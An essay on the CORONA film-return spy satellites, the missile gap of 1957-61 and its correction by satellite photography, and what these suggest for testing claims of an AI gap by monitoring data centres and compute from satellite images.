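# The CORONA spy satellites and the missile gap as precedents for AI policy

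## How the CORONA satellites took photographs and returned the film

CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite programme, photographed the Soviet Union and other countries on film from 1960 to 1972. By September 1961 its pictures, together with other intelligence, had shown that a feared Soviet lead in long-range missiles did not exist. Some people now cite the programme to argue that governments should test claims about a rival's AI strength by observing its computing power. Others, including the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, cite it to argue that the American state should adopt AI as ambitiously as it adopted the frontier technology of that time.

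### A country closed to view

American officials worried about the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. Nobody had a defence against one in flight. Soviet engineers first flew one successfully in August 1957, and from then on American officials badly wanted to know how many the Soviet Union had built and where they were. The government gave its formal answer in the National Intelligence Estimates, which were written judgements agreed among the American intelligence agencies, though an agency could record its dissent.

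The agencies had very little information about the Soviet ICBM programme. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the missile gap by Bird and Bird, describes how Stalin restored harsh peacetime security after the Second World War. Westerners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and a Soviet citizen who talked to one risked the attention of the secret police. The CIA had few well-placed agents inside the country. Bird and Bird call the early Estimates of the ICBM programme "a collection of possibilities".

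Cameras overhead offered a way round this. The United States first tried high-altitude balloons, which Eisenhower stopped in March 1956 after Soviet protests. The U-2, a spy plane that flew at around 70,000 feet, followed that July and made 24 deep flights into Soviet airspace over four years. McDonald (1995), in *CORONA*, puts its total coverage at about one million square miles, roughly a tenth of the area the agencies wanted to see. Each flight put an American pilot illegally over Soviet territory, so Eisenhower rationed them. He stopped the flights in March 1958 and allowed a limited number again from July 1959.

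On 1 May 1960 a Soviet anti-aircraft missile exploded behind a U-2 at 70,500 feet over Sverdlovsk. The Soviets captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and Eisenhower halted all flights over the country. According to *About CORONA*, the CIA's short public history, the planes had not found a single ICBM base by then. The remaining option was spy satellites, which passed far above the reach of Soviet air defences, but the American ones had not yet returned a picture.

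### One mission, from launch to catch

A CORONA flight began at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where a Thor rocket lifted a second stage called the Agena. In orbit, the Agena stayed attached to the camera and supplied power, guidance and radio for the whole mission. It passed close to both poles at an altitude of roughly 100 nautical miles. Each orbit took about an hour and a half, and because the Earth turned underneath, each pass crossed a strip of ground further west than the one before. Within a few days, the camera had passed over most of the Soviet Union.

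Other early satellites spun to keep themselves steady, but the Agena had to keep a camera pointed down at the Earth. This meant holding still in all three axes, which no satellite had done before. *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995) explains that sensors located the Earth's horizon and small jets of cold gas corrected any drift.

The panoramic camera swept from side to side across the line of flight, through an arc of 70 degrees, and exposed a long, narrow strip of film with each sweep. A moving mechanism compensated for the satellite's forward motion, which would otherwise have smeared the picture. Each frame covered about 10 by 120 miles of ground, according to CIA's *CORONA* (2015). An onboard timer ran through commands that technicians had punched into a tape before launch. The exposed film travelled over rollers and wound onto a reel inside the film-return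 capsule.

*CORONA System Information*, from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites, describes how the film capsule returned to Earth. The Agena pitched nose-down and released the capsule, and small jets set it spinning to keep it pointed in the same direction. A retro-rocket then fired against the direction of travel, slowing the capsule enough for it to fall out of orbit. If the spin failed, the rocket could push in the wrong direction and the film would be lost. After the rocket fired, more jets stopped the spin. These steps took place between 550,000 and 800,000 feet, or 100 to 150 miles up. The capsule shed its spent rocket section, entered the atmosphere behind a heat shield, dropped the shield and opened a parachute.

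An Air Force C-119 cargo plane waited over the Pacific near Hawaii, trailing poles and hooks to snag the capsule's parachute. On the first successful catch, according to HistoryNet's *Spy Intelligence From the Sky*, the pilot slowed to 120 knots and the crew hooked the capsule at 8,500 feet on the third pass, after two narrow misses. The capsule could float, so a ship or helicopter could fetch it from the sea if the planes failed.

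### Why the satellites did not transmit their pictures

The Air Force also tried sending photographs down by radio instead of returning the film. Its Samos satellite developed the film on board, scanned it with a moving spot of light, and transmitted the result whenever a ground station was in view, but this was too slow to send many pictures. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* reports that a single frame from the second Samos camera took five to eight minutes to send. Colonel William King, who ran Samos, estimated that a film-return satellite could photograph 100 targets a day for three days and have every picture ready three days after recovery, while a transmitting satellite would need 40 days of reliable operation to supply the same pictures. Brigadier General Robert Greer, who was responsible for the Air Force's reconnaissance satellites, calculated that matching one three-day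 CORONA mission would take two transmitting satellites and ten ground stations. One Samos satellite did transmit pictures in January 1961, but they showed nothing smaller than about 100 feet, and the Air Force soon gave up the method.

Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had expected this. NRO's *CORONA* traces the choice of film return to a White House meeting in December 1957, where the two men and the officials in charge agreed to separate film return from the Air Force's larger satellite project and develop it quickly as a stopgap.

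CORONA's photographs reached interpreters days or even weeks after they were taken, because the capsule had to be flown home and the film developed. The delay hardly mattered for counting bombers or missile sites, since a launch site takes many months to build, but it made the pictures nearly useless in a crisis. Albert Wheelon, the CIA official in charge of new collection technology in 1963, said the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown him "how irrelevant satellite systems were to current intelligence". The United States had no satellite that could send good pictures within minutes until it launched the first KENNEN in December 1976, more than four years after the last CORONA flight.

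### The failures, and how to count them

Eisenhower approved CORONA on 7 February 1958. Newspapers had already linked the Air Force's satellite project to spying, so he had the Air Force pretend to cancel the film-return part and secretly moved it to the CIA, which ran it jointly with the Air Force. The government told the public that the launches belonged to "Discoverer", a series of scientific satellites that would carry animals into orbit. Secrecy was useful practically as well as diplomatically, because the planners expected the first cameras to show only objects 50 to 100 feet across, and a government that knew about such a camera could easily have fooled the United States with dummies.

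The first launch attempt failed in January 1959, when a timer malfunctioned and set off the Agena's small separation rockets while the whole assembly was still on the launch pad. CIA's *CORONA Program History Volume V System Integration* (1976), an internal account, gives the attempt an "approximate 'six inch apogee'". Someone later deleted the attempt from the records.

CORONA's first successful photographic mission, in August 1960, was its ninth attempt at photography. McDonald's mission table shows that five of the 13 earlier Discoverer launches carried no reconnaissance camera. These were the first three Discoverers, along with Discoverers XII and XIII, which tested the recovery system. Discoverer IV carried the first camera in June 1959. The usual account, which CIA still gives, is that CORONA failed 13 times and succeeded on the fourteenth try. This is correct only as a count of Discoverer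 launches, and it treats Discoverer XIII as a failure although that flight did everything its builders intended.

Of the eight failed camera flights, four never reached orbit, and the camera broke down on three others. On the eighth, Discoverer XI in April 1960, the camera finally worked, but the capsule was lost.

Two of the causes were hard to find. The early film had an acetate base, which turned brittle in a vacuum and crumbled as it ran over the rollers. According to the CIA history, it maddened the engineers that a camera could pass its vacuum test on the ground and still fail in flight. Kodak solved the problem by putting the emulsion on polyester, and Discoverer XI carried the new film. That flight exposed the other fault, which was in the small hot-gas rockets that spun the capsule. Ground tests confirmed that the rockets were unreliable, and the programme stopped flying while engineers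 built a cold-gas replacement.

Discoverer XII, the first flight with the new system, failed to reach orbit. Discoverer XIII went up on 10 August 1960 with an American flag in its capsule and no film. A mix-up in communications kept the planes from catching the capsule, and a Navy helicopter picked it out of the sea 330 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii. The capsule was the first object anyone had recovered from orbit. Discoverer XIV followed on 18 August with a camera and 3,000 feet of film, and the C-119 caught its capsule the next day. One of the pictures showed a Soviet bomber base at Mys Shmidta, 400 miles from Alaska.

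This one flight photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined, about 1.65 million square miles compared with one million. It may not have brought back more usable photography, though. By McDonald's account, cloud hid about half the ground on most CORONA missions, and if the 1.65 million includes clouded ground, the clear part may have been smaller than the area the U-2s had covered. The U-2 also took its pictures from 13 miles up instead of 100 or more, and they were far sharper. The CIA calls the first satellite images "grainy and of limited utility".

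CORONA missions continued to fail after the first successes in August 1960, although Lockheed's programme manager, James Plummer, remembered everything after Discoverer XIII as "smooth sailing". The next three camera flights produced nothing, and only one more mission succeeded before June 1961, in December. In 1962, nearly half the film from a run of four missions was badly marked because rubber rollers had built up static electricity and discharged it onto the film, an effect known as corona discharge.

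### What the pictures could show

Analysts measure the sharpness of such photographs by ground resolution, roughly the size of the smallest object that shows up as a separate mark. An interpreter can recognise what kind of thing an object is only if it spans several times the resolution, and four times is a fair rule of thumb. The table applies that rule to each camera's best resolution. The resolutions, dates and successful missions come from the US Geological Survey's catalogue, *Declassified Satellite Imagery*. KH stands for Keyhole, the code name for the cameras.

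| Camera | Film returned | Successful missions | Best ground resolution | Rough size needed to recognise an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KH-1 | Aug 1960 | 1 | 40 feet | 160 feet |
| KH-2 | Dec 1960 – July 1961 | 3 | 30 feet | 120 feet |
| KH-3 | Aug – Dec 1961 | 5 | 25 feet | 100 feet |
| KH-4 | Feb 1962 – Dec 1963 | 20 | 25 feet | 100 feet |
| KH-4A | Aug 1963 – Sept 1969 | 49 | 9 feet | 35 feet |
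| KH-4B | Sept 1967 – May 1972 | 16 | 6 feet | 25 feet |

At a resolution of 40 feet, an interpreter could pick out the runway and parking apron at Mys Shmidta, but a heavy bomber, with a wingspan of some 160 feet, was barely recognisable. An ICBM, about ten feet thick, did not show at all, so interpreters had to look for the larger things around it, such as launch pads, perimeter roads and fences. By August 1966, a KH-4A picture of the airfield at Dolon in Kazakhstan was sharp enough for interpreters to tell bombers from transport planes. With the last camera, they could recognise a lorry, though probably not its model, and still could not see a person.

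The resolution figures for the early cameras are uncertain. The NRO gives ten feet for the KH-2 and KH-3, much finer than the USGS figure, and McDonald puts the Mys Shmidta picture at about 25 feet.

The satellites also improved in ways other than sharpness. From 1962 the KH-4 carried two cameras, one tilted 15 degrees forward and the other 15 degrees back. They photographed the same ground from different angles, which let interpreters measure heights. The KH-4A added a second capsule, so the satellite could return half its film and keep taking photographs. The film load rose from 3,000 feet on the first successful flight to 32,000 feet, and missions eventually lengthened from one day to as many as 19.

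Both the CIA and the NRO count 145 launches. The CIA history lists 145 Agena vehicles and 141 reconnaissance payloads, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 130 launches without explaining the difference. The USGS lists 94 successful CORONA missions, which produced more than 800,000 images. Some sources give 860,000, which includes images from two smaller sister programmes, ARGON, which made maps, and LANYARD, a short-lived attempt at sharper pictures.

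The last CORONA satellite was launched on 25 May 1972, and a plane caught its final capsule six days later. The film stayed secret until February 1995, when President Clinton ordered its release. Ruffner (1995) published the first declassified documents in *CORONA*. The film went to the National Archives and a copy went to the USGS, which will scan any frame for $30.

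## How the missile gap arose and how it was disproved

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, or soon would. Newspapers and politicians called this the missile gap. The belief began with a National Intelligence Estimate that American intelligence agencies wrote in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The estimate forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961. The agencies first photographed a Soviet ICBM base more than three years after the estimate.

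### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

The number 500 originally referred to bombers, according to a chapter by Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts guessed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The analysts estimated the floor space of the Bison factory, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up with practice, and that the Soviets would soon build a second factory. From this they projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, which was also roughly the number that the Air Force thought the Soviets needed to attack the United States.

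CIA economists found the mistake by reading tail numbers. The Bisons that the attachés photographed had numbers ending in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, never 15 to 19, so the factory was making them in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The agencies gave up the bomber forecast after Sputnik. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

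The missile estimates used the same kind of arithmetic. In the evidence annex to the June 1961 Estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies reasoned that one large factory, which they had not yet identified, could build 10 to 15 ICBMs a month at its peak and would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961.

Analysts also based their estimates on what they thought the Soviets wanted. In the Estimate of August 1960, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies conceded that they could not positively identify any launch site outside the test range, so they relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas and on the damage Soviet planners might expect a given number of missiles to do. They also calculated how many ICBMs it would take to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, but the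 answer varied so much with the assumptions that they could not use it.

Some evidence counted against a missile gap. By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs, and an American manufacturer judged that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan.

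The agencies still disagreed, because they gave different weight to the absence of evidence. Army Intelligence objected in a footnote to the August 1960 Estimate that its colleagues were setting aside "negative indications" and overestimating as a result. The Air Force thought the missiles existed and that American intelligence collection was missing them. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, their figures were 200, 400 and 700.

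These estimates match the services' budget interests suspiciously well. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for a large American one, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money. The CIA had an interest too. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados points out that the agency was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the services regarded as theirs. But self-interest explains only the order of the estimates, since even the lowest was more than ten times too high, and the Army and Navy had good reason to go lower. The agencies all made the more ordinary mistake of assuming that continued tests of the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, meant the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers.

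### Khrushchev's boasts and the 1960 election

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper for their superiors. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied, "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power," according to *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann's history for the Arms Control Association.

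Tim Naftali, another historian on the JFK Library panel, says the Soviet government was short of money. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the Americans would exploit his weakness in the meantime, so he hid it.

Democrats had an electoral reason to raise the missile gap. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned that the most critical years of the gap would probably be 1960 to 1964. Early in 1960 he told the Senate that the country was "gambling with our survival". Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because an aide had looked into an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers that never appeared, but he could not explain his confidence without revealing the U-2.

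Eisenhower's officials made the controversy worse by changing how they estimated Soviet missile numbers. Until 1960 they had told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, and critics compared this maximum with the number the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, switched to the number the Soviets would probably build. This was a better measure, but it lowered the Soviet figures in an election year. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearings, demanded to know why the method had changed.

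Kennedy had been briefed on the intelligence during the campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter in which Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told Eisenhower that he had briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, including on Soviet missiles. Kennedy still said in October that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The briefing probably gave him little reason to stop saying this, because Dulles himself backed the CIA's figure of 150 Soviet missiles for the following summer and, when Kennedy asked how the American programme compared, referred him to the Defense Department.

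### The correction of 1961

Less than three weeks into Kennedy's presidency, his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Newspapers reported the next day that there was no gap. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, the White House spent over an hour deciding what to say before the press secretary called the stories "absolutely wrong". Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March that any gap was in America's favour.

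If so, they reached that conclusion before their own intelligence agencies, which did not agree until September. The table shows how many ICBM launchers each side believed the Soviet Union had in the summer of 1961.

| Date of estimate | CIA | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

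In June the agencies still could not tell whether they had found so few sites because the Soviets had built few or because American coverage was poor. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, Cabell, warned the White House that the figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*). He now believed the Soviets had deliberately deployed only a small force of the cumbersome SS-6 while they developed a better missile. The agencies adopted this view on 21 September in a new Estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth for some months.

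Even this was too high. The usual figure for Soviet ICBMs in 1961 is four, from later CIA analysis that counted four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Other counts differ because they use different dates or count different things. Thielmann gives two missiles deployed at the end of 1960, which could be consistent with four launchers if two stood empty. Test pads also complicate the count. The test range at Tyuratam had two large pads that could fire an SS-6, and the September estimators included the range when they calculated the smallest salvo the Soviets could fire. If the four launchers were all at operational bases, adding those pads would make six. The Soviet force was tiny on any of these counts, and Thielmann concludes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

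### What each source contributed

The U-2 photographed Tyuratam in August 1957 and also covered Kapustin Yar, where the Soviets tested shorter-range missiles. Its pictures showed what Soviet launch facilities looked like but not how many the Soviets had built elsewhere, because the planes never reached most of the areas where ICBMs were likely to be. Powers was on his way to photograph two of the most important suspected bases, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, when the Soviets shot him down.

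CORONA photographed those areas. A mission in December 1960 returned the first pictures of an ICBM base, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and interpreters found two more complexes in photographs from June and July 1961. The missiles were too small to see, but by then the analysts knew that bases in the field closely resembled the installations at the test ranges. The satellites also showed that many suspected areas had no ICBM complex, which mattered more to the estimate than the bases they found. According to a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, the agencies did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 base until 1962, after the argument over the missile gap had ended.

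Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, first met his handlers in April 1961. A CIA report that May gave his view that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme that barely existed, although he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. CIA analysts did not think his word alone was enough, but the report led Inlow to reconsider the earlier evidence for a large force, and he concluded that it "really hadn't been much".

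Activity at the test range helped to explain why the force was so small. The SS-6 was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, travelled long distances only by rail, and burned propellants that crews could not store in the missile for long. In October 1960 a new missile, the SS-7, exploded at Tyuratam. Analysts worked out what had happened partly from the unusual number of planes that flew in afterwards. When SS-7 launches resumed in February 1961, it became plausible that the Soviets had decided to wait for it rather than build many SS-6s, which made the empty photographs easier to believe.

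### Proving a negative

The September estimators claimed good coverage of just over half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. They listed five confirmed or possible complexes. They had already suspected Yur'ya, Plesetsk and Verkhnyaya Salda, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma, so there could be other complexes that nobody suspected.

A rough calculation shows why the agencies could still rule out a large force. If each complex had eight launchers, as the agencies assumed for the new ones, an operational force of about 100 launchers, the top of the June range, would need 12 complexes. With an even chance of spotting each one, the agencies would miss all 12 about one time in 4,000. They would miss two complexes, with 16 launchers between them, one time in four. Half coverage could therefore rule out hundreds of missiles but not a dozen or so. The agencies allowed for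 a few undetected complexes at the top of their range of 10 to 25.

The calculation fails if the Soviets were hiding missiles where the satellites could not find them, as some Air Force officers believed. Kaplan describes briefings in which the Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff said ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs could not completely rule this out. The best reply was that an SS-6 needed a rail spur, heavy lifting equipment and, according to the CIA annex, storage for at least five large tank cars of propellant, all of which would have attracted attention at a monastery.

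The agencies also forecast that the Soviets would have between about 75 and 125 launchers in mid-1963. For the high figure, they assumed that eight complexes were under construction and that the Soviets would start four more by the end of 1961. Twelve complexes of eight launchers make 96, and the 25 launchers that might already exist bring the total to 121. For the low figure, they assumed six complexes under construction and two more to come, which makes 64 launchers, and added an existing force of 10. The later count for mid-1963 was 91, while the Air Force had predicted about 250.

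Launch complexes took a long time to build, which helped the agencies forecast. To reach even the high figure, the Soviets would have had to cut construction time to about 18 months, so almost any complex ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961, and a satellite might see it. For later years, the agencies would have had to guess at decisions that Soviet leaders had perhaps not yet made, so they declined to give a number.

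### What the new evidence left unchanged

The head of Air Force Intelligence dissented from the September estimate. He believed the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers, would have 100 by mid-1962, and posed a "serious threat" to American nuclear forces. His figure had fallen by more than half since June, so the photographs had evidently changed his view too.

The same evidence confirmed that the Soviets had a large force of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In June the agencies had estimated that there were 250 to 300 launchers. They kept that estimate in September with more confidence, because they had firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. They also learned that most if not all of these missiles used fixed sites. They had previously thought the missiles were mobile.

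The public learned of this within days, when the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done as much as anyone to promote the gap, wrote on 25 September that the Soviets had "well under 50 ICBMs". The government made its own announcement on 21 October, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia (Gilpatric, 1961, *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*). Time's *Our Real Strength* printed excerpts in which Gilpatric said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. The excerpts do not give a count of Soviet missiles or mention satellites.

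Naftali thinks the speech did serious harm. Nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately that they knew he was bluffing, although the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him. Soviet records that became available decades later show that Khrushchev responded to having his bluff exposed by applying pressure around the world, and Naftali believes this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is one historian's interpretation, and Khrushchev had other reasons to send missiles to Cuba.

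### Why the American build-up continued

On 23 September, two days after the new estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying more missiles. McNamara's list, summarised for the White House in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2*, included six more Polaris missile submarines and 150 more Minutemen, the new American ICBM, in addition to the 600 Minutemen already on order. By November, according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, McNamara was asking for another 100 and the Air Force for another 600.

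One defence of the build-up is that it never depended on a gap. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that in January 1961 a Pentagon study group advised McNamara to build a force that could survive any attack and retaliate. The group argued that this was possible even against threats far larger than the intelligence estimates. McNamara also wanted enough weapons to hit military targets if deterrence failed. The number of Soviet missiles has little effect on the first aim, but fewer Soviet bases mean fewer targets for the second, so on that reasoning the September estimate should have reduced the number of weapons needed.

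The Soviets might also have caught up. The estimators thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, and American missiles took years to build as well. Naftali says that when Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles, the answer was that nobody wanted to risk a sudden Soviet programme leaving the United States behind four years later. Naftali calls that answer political. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap, and being blamed for a real one would have been very awkward for him.

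The Soviet count seems to have had little to do with it, because McNamara had circulated his proposals to the services on 29 August, before the agencies revised their estimate. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay (1961) was already complaining on behalf of the Air Force that the proposals were too small. McNamara did plan to slow orders, but according to Taylor this was mainly because most of the force McNamara wanted was already on order. The lower count may have helped McNamara turn down the Air Force's request for 600, although Taylor does not mention it.

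By the end of 1963, the strategic case for more missiles looked weak even inside the government. Gordon (1963) argued in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that McNamara's own analysis made the need for any Minutemen beyond the 950 already approved "questionable", but the United States built a total of 1,000.

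## The case for testing claims of an AI gap by monitoring compute

An AI gap is a claimed lead of one country over another in AI. The lead may lie in the quality of the country's models, in how widely people use them, or in compute, the computing power that trains and runs them. Most compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Compute monitoring means observing those chips, the buildings around them and their power supply. The argument for using it to test claims of an AI gap goes roughly like this:

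1. People tend to overestimate a rival's strength when they cannot see it.
2. The most advanced AI models need large data centres, which satellites can see.
3. So observation can correct false claims about who is ahead, and could later help states check that others are keeping an agreement on AI.

### Who compares AI with the missile gap

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) likens warnings about an "AI gap" with China to fears of a missile gap in the late 1950s. It also cites the atomic bomb, which American scientists worked on mainly because they feared a German one, although Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article recommends gathering more intelligence about rivals and judging it soberly, but warns that software may be harder to verify than older military technology. It does not mention CORONA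 or satellite monitoring. It also overstates the quality of the intelligence in 1961 by quoting Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, as saying that the Estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, a figure that came only from later analysis.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also compared AI with the missile gap. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) applies the comparison to the dispute over whether the United States should slow its AI development. Opponents of a slowdown say China would then win the race, and Vagle answers that they misread what China can do.

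People who propose monitoring AI by satellite mostly cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite imagery among ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check states' reports of their nuclear activities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) cites the same agency. Both base their arguments on satellites in general, not on CORONA.

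The missile gap and the German bomb are weak evidence that people tend to overestimate what they cannot see. Both fears turned out to be wrong, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. People can also underestimate a rival's hidden strength. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute, gives an example in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about three million chip dies, the working pieces of silicon, for the Chinese company Huawei, which had got around American export controls by ordering through another firm. Heim estimates that together the dies have the computing power of about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2023. Anyone who had counted only China's legal imports and its own factories' output would have greatly underestimated Chinese compute. The case for monitoring compute still holds, because it requires only that people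 make large mistakes without monitoring, but the results will sometimes make a rival more frightening.

### How satellites came to verify a treaty

Arms control is CORONA's clearest link to a future agreement on AI. By 1968, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, American analysts trusted CORONA's coverage enough to state flatly that the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limiting defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement limiting the missiles themselves.

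Each side would check on the other with its own "national technical means", a euphemism for satellites and other instruments that a state can use without its rival's help, so neither had to admit inspectors. Article XII of the ABM Treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them. Richard Helms, the CIA director, said that year that photographic satellites were the primary means of verification, and credited CORONA with pioneering them. The last CORONA satellite went up in the same week as the signing, so newer satellites did the monitoring.

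One of these was HEXAGON, which the Nixon administration had cancelled in 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, the CIA analyst who had reconsidered the evidence for a large Soviet force in 1961, helped save it by writing a series of papers showing that the American proposals for SALT all assumed the wide-area photographs HEXAGON would take.

The negotiators mostly limited things that a camera could count, and postponed limits on missiles with several warheads. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, and a satellite would probably spot a third while the Soviets were building it. It was much harder to judge the quality of weapons from photographs than to count them. Some American defence technologists feared that the Soviets could upgrade the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, to shoot down ballistic missiles, and photographs could not show whether this was possible. The argument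 largely died down in 1970, after a Soviet official confirmed the CIA's view that an upgrade would mean replacing nearly every component. Throughout the talks, NRO officials worried that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites.

### What a satellite can show of a data centre

Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most of their cooling equipment sits outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites, explains in its *Methodology* that analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse by this equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Companies sell satellite images with pixels 30 to 50 centimetres across, sharper than anything CORONA returned, so governments are no longer the only ones able to observe these sites. The Federation of American Scientists' study tested such images on two sites.

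In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the claim was true. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and on 22 August the foundation at the eastern end was still bare. Khazna may have meant something other than the thin metal frames visible in the images, but if it meant those frames, they were only nearing completion in August.

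Ajman is a fair but small demonstration. The pictures showed that Khazna had exaggerated its progress by some months, at a site whose position and planned size it had itself announced. Khazna's statements also revealed the delay. It first said the centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then in April gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase.

Estimating the capacity of Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is closer to the problem of measuring a rival. Epoch AI identifies the cooling units, counts them and their fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the site can draw. Epoch AI estimated Colossus's capacity at 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

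The analyst must then convert power into a number of chips. Colossus has about 200,000 chips, so at 300 megawatts each accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 megawatts would supply about 133,000 chips and 500 megawatts about 333,000. An analyst with only the pictures could say that Colossus was one of the largest AI sites in the world, but could easily be wrong by half about the number of chips, even if they knew which chips were inside.

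The assumed ratio of compute to power matters more than the fans do. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the computing equipment at a Google site in Nebraska uses 237 megawatts and has the computing power of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100s for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and compute by about four and a half times, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Applying today's ratio to the 2028 site would give little more than a third of its projected compute.

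### What the pictures leave out

In late 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from them. The study acknowledges that images cannot show chips under a roof, but argues that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

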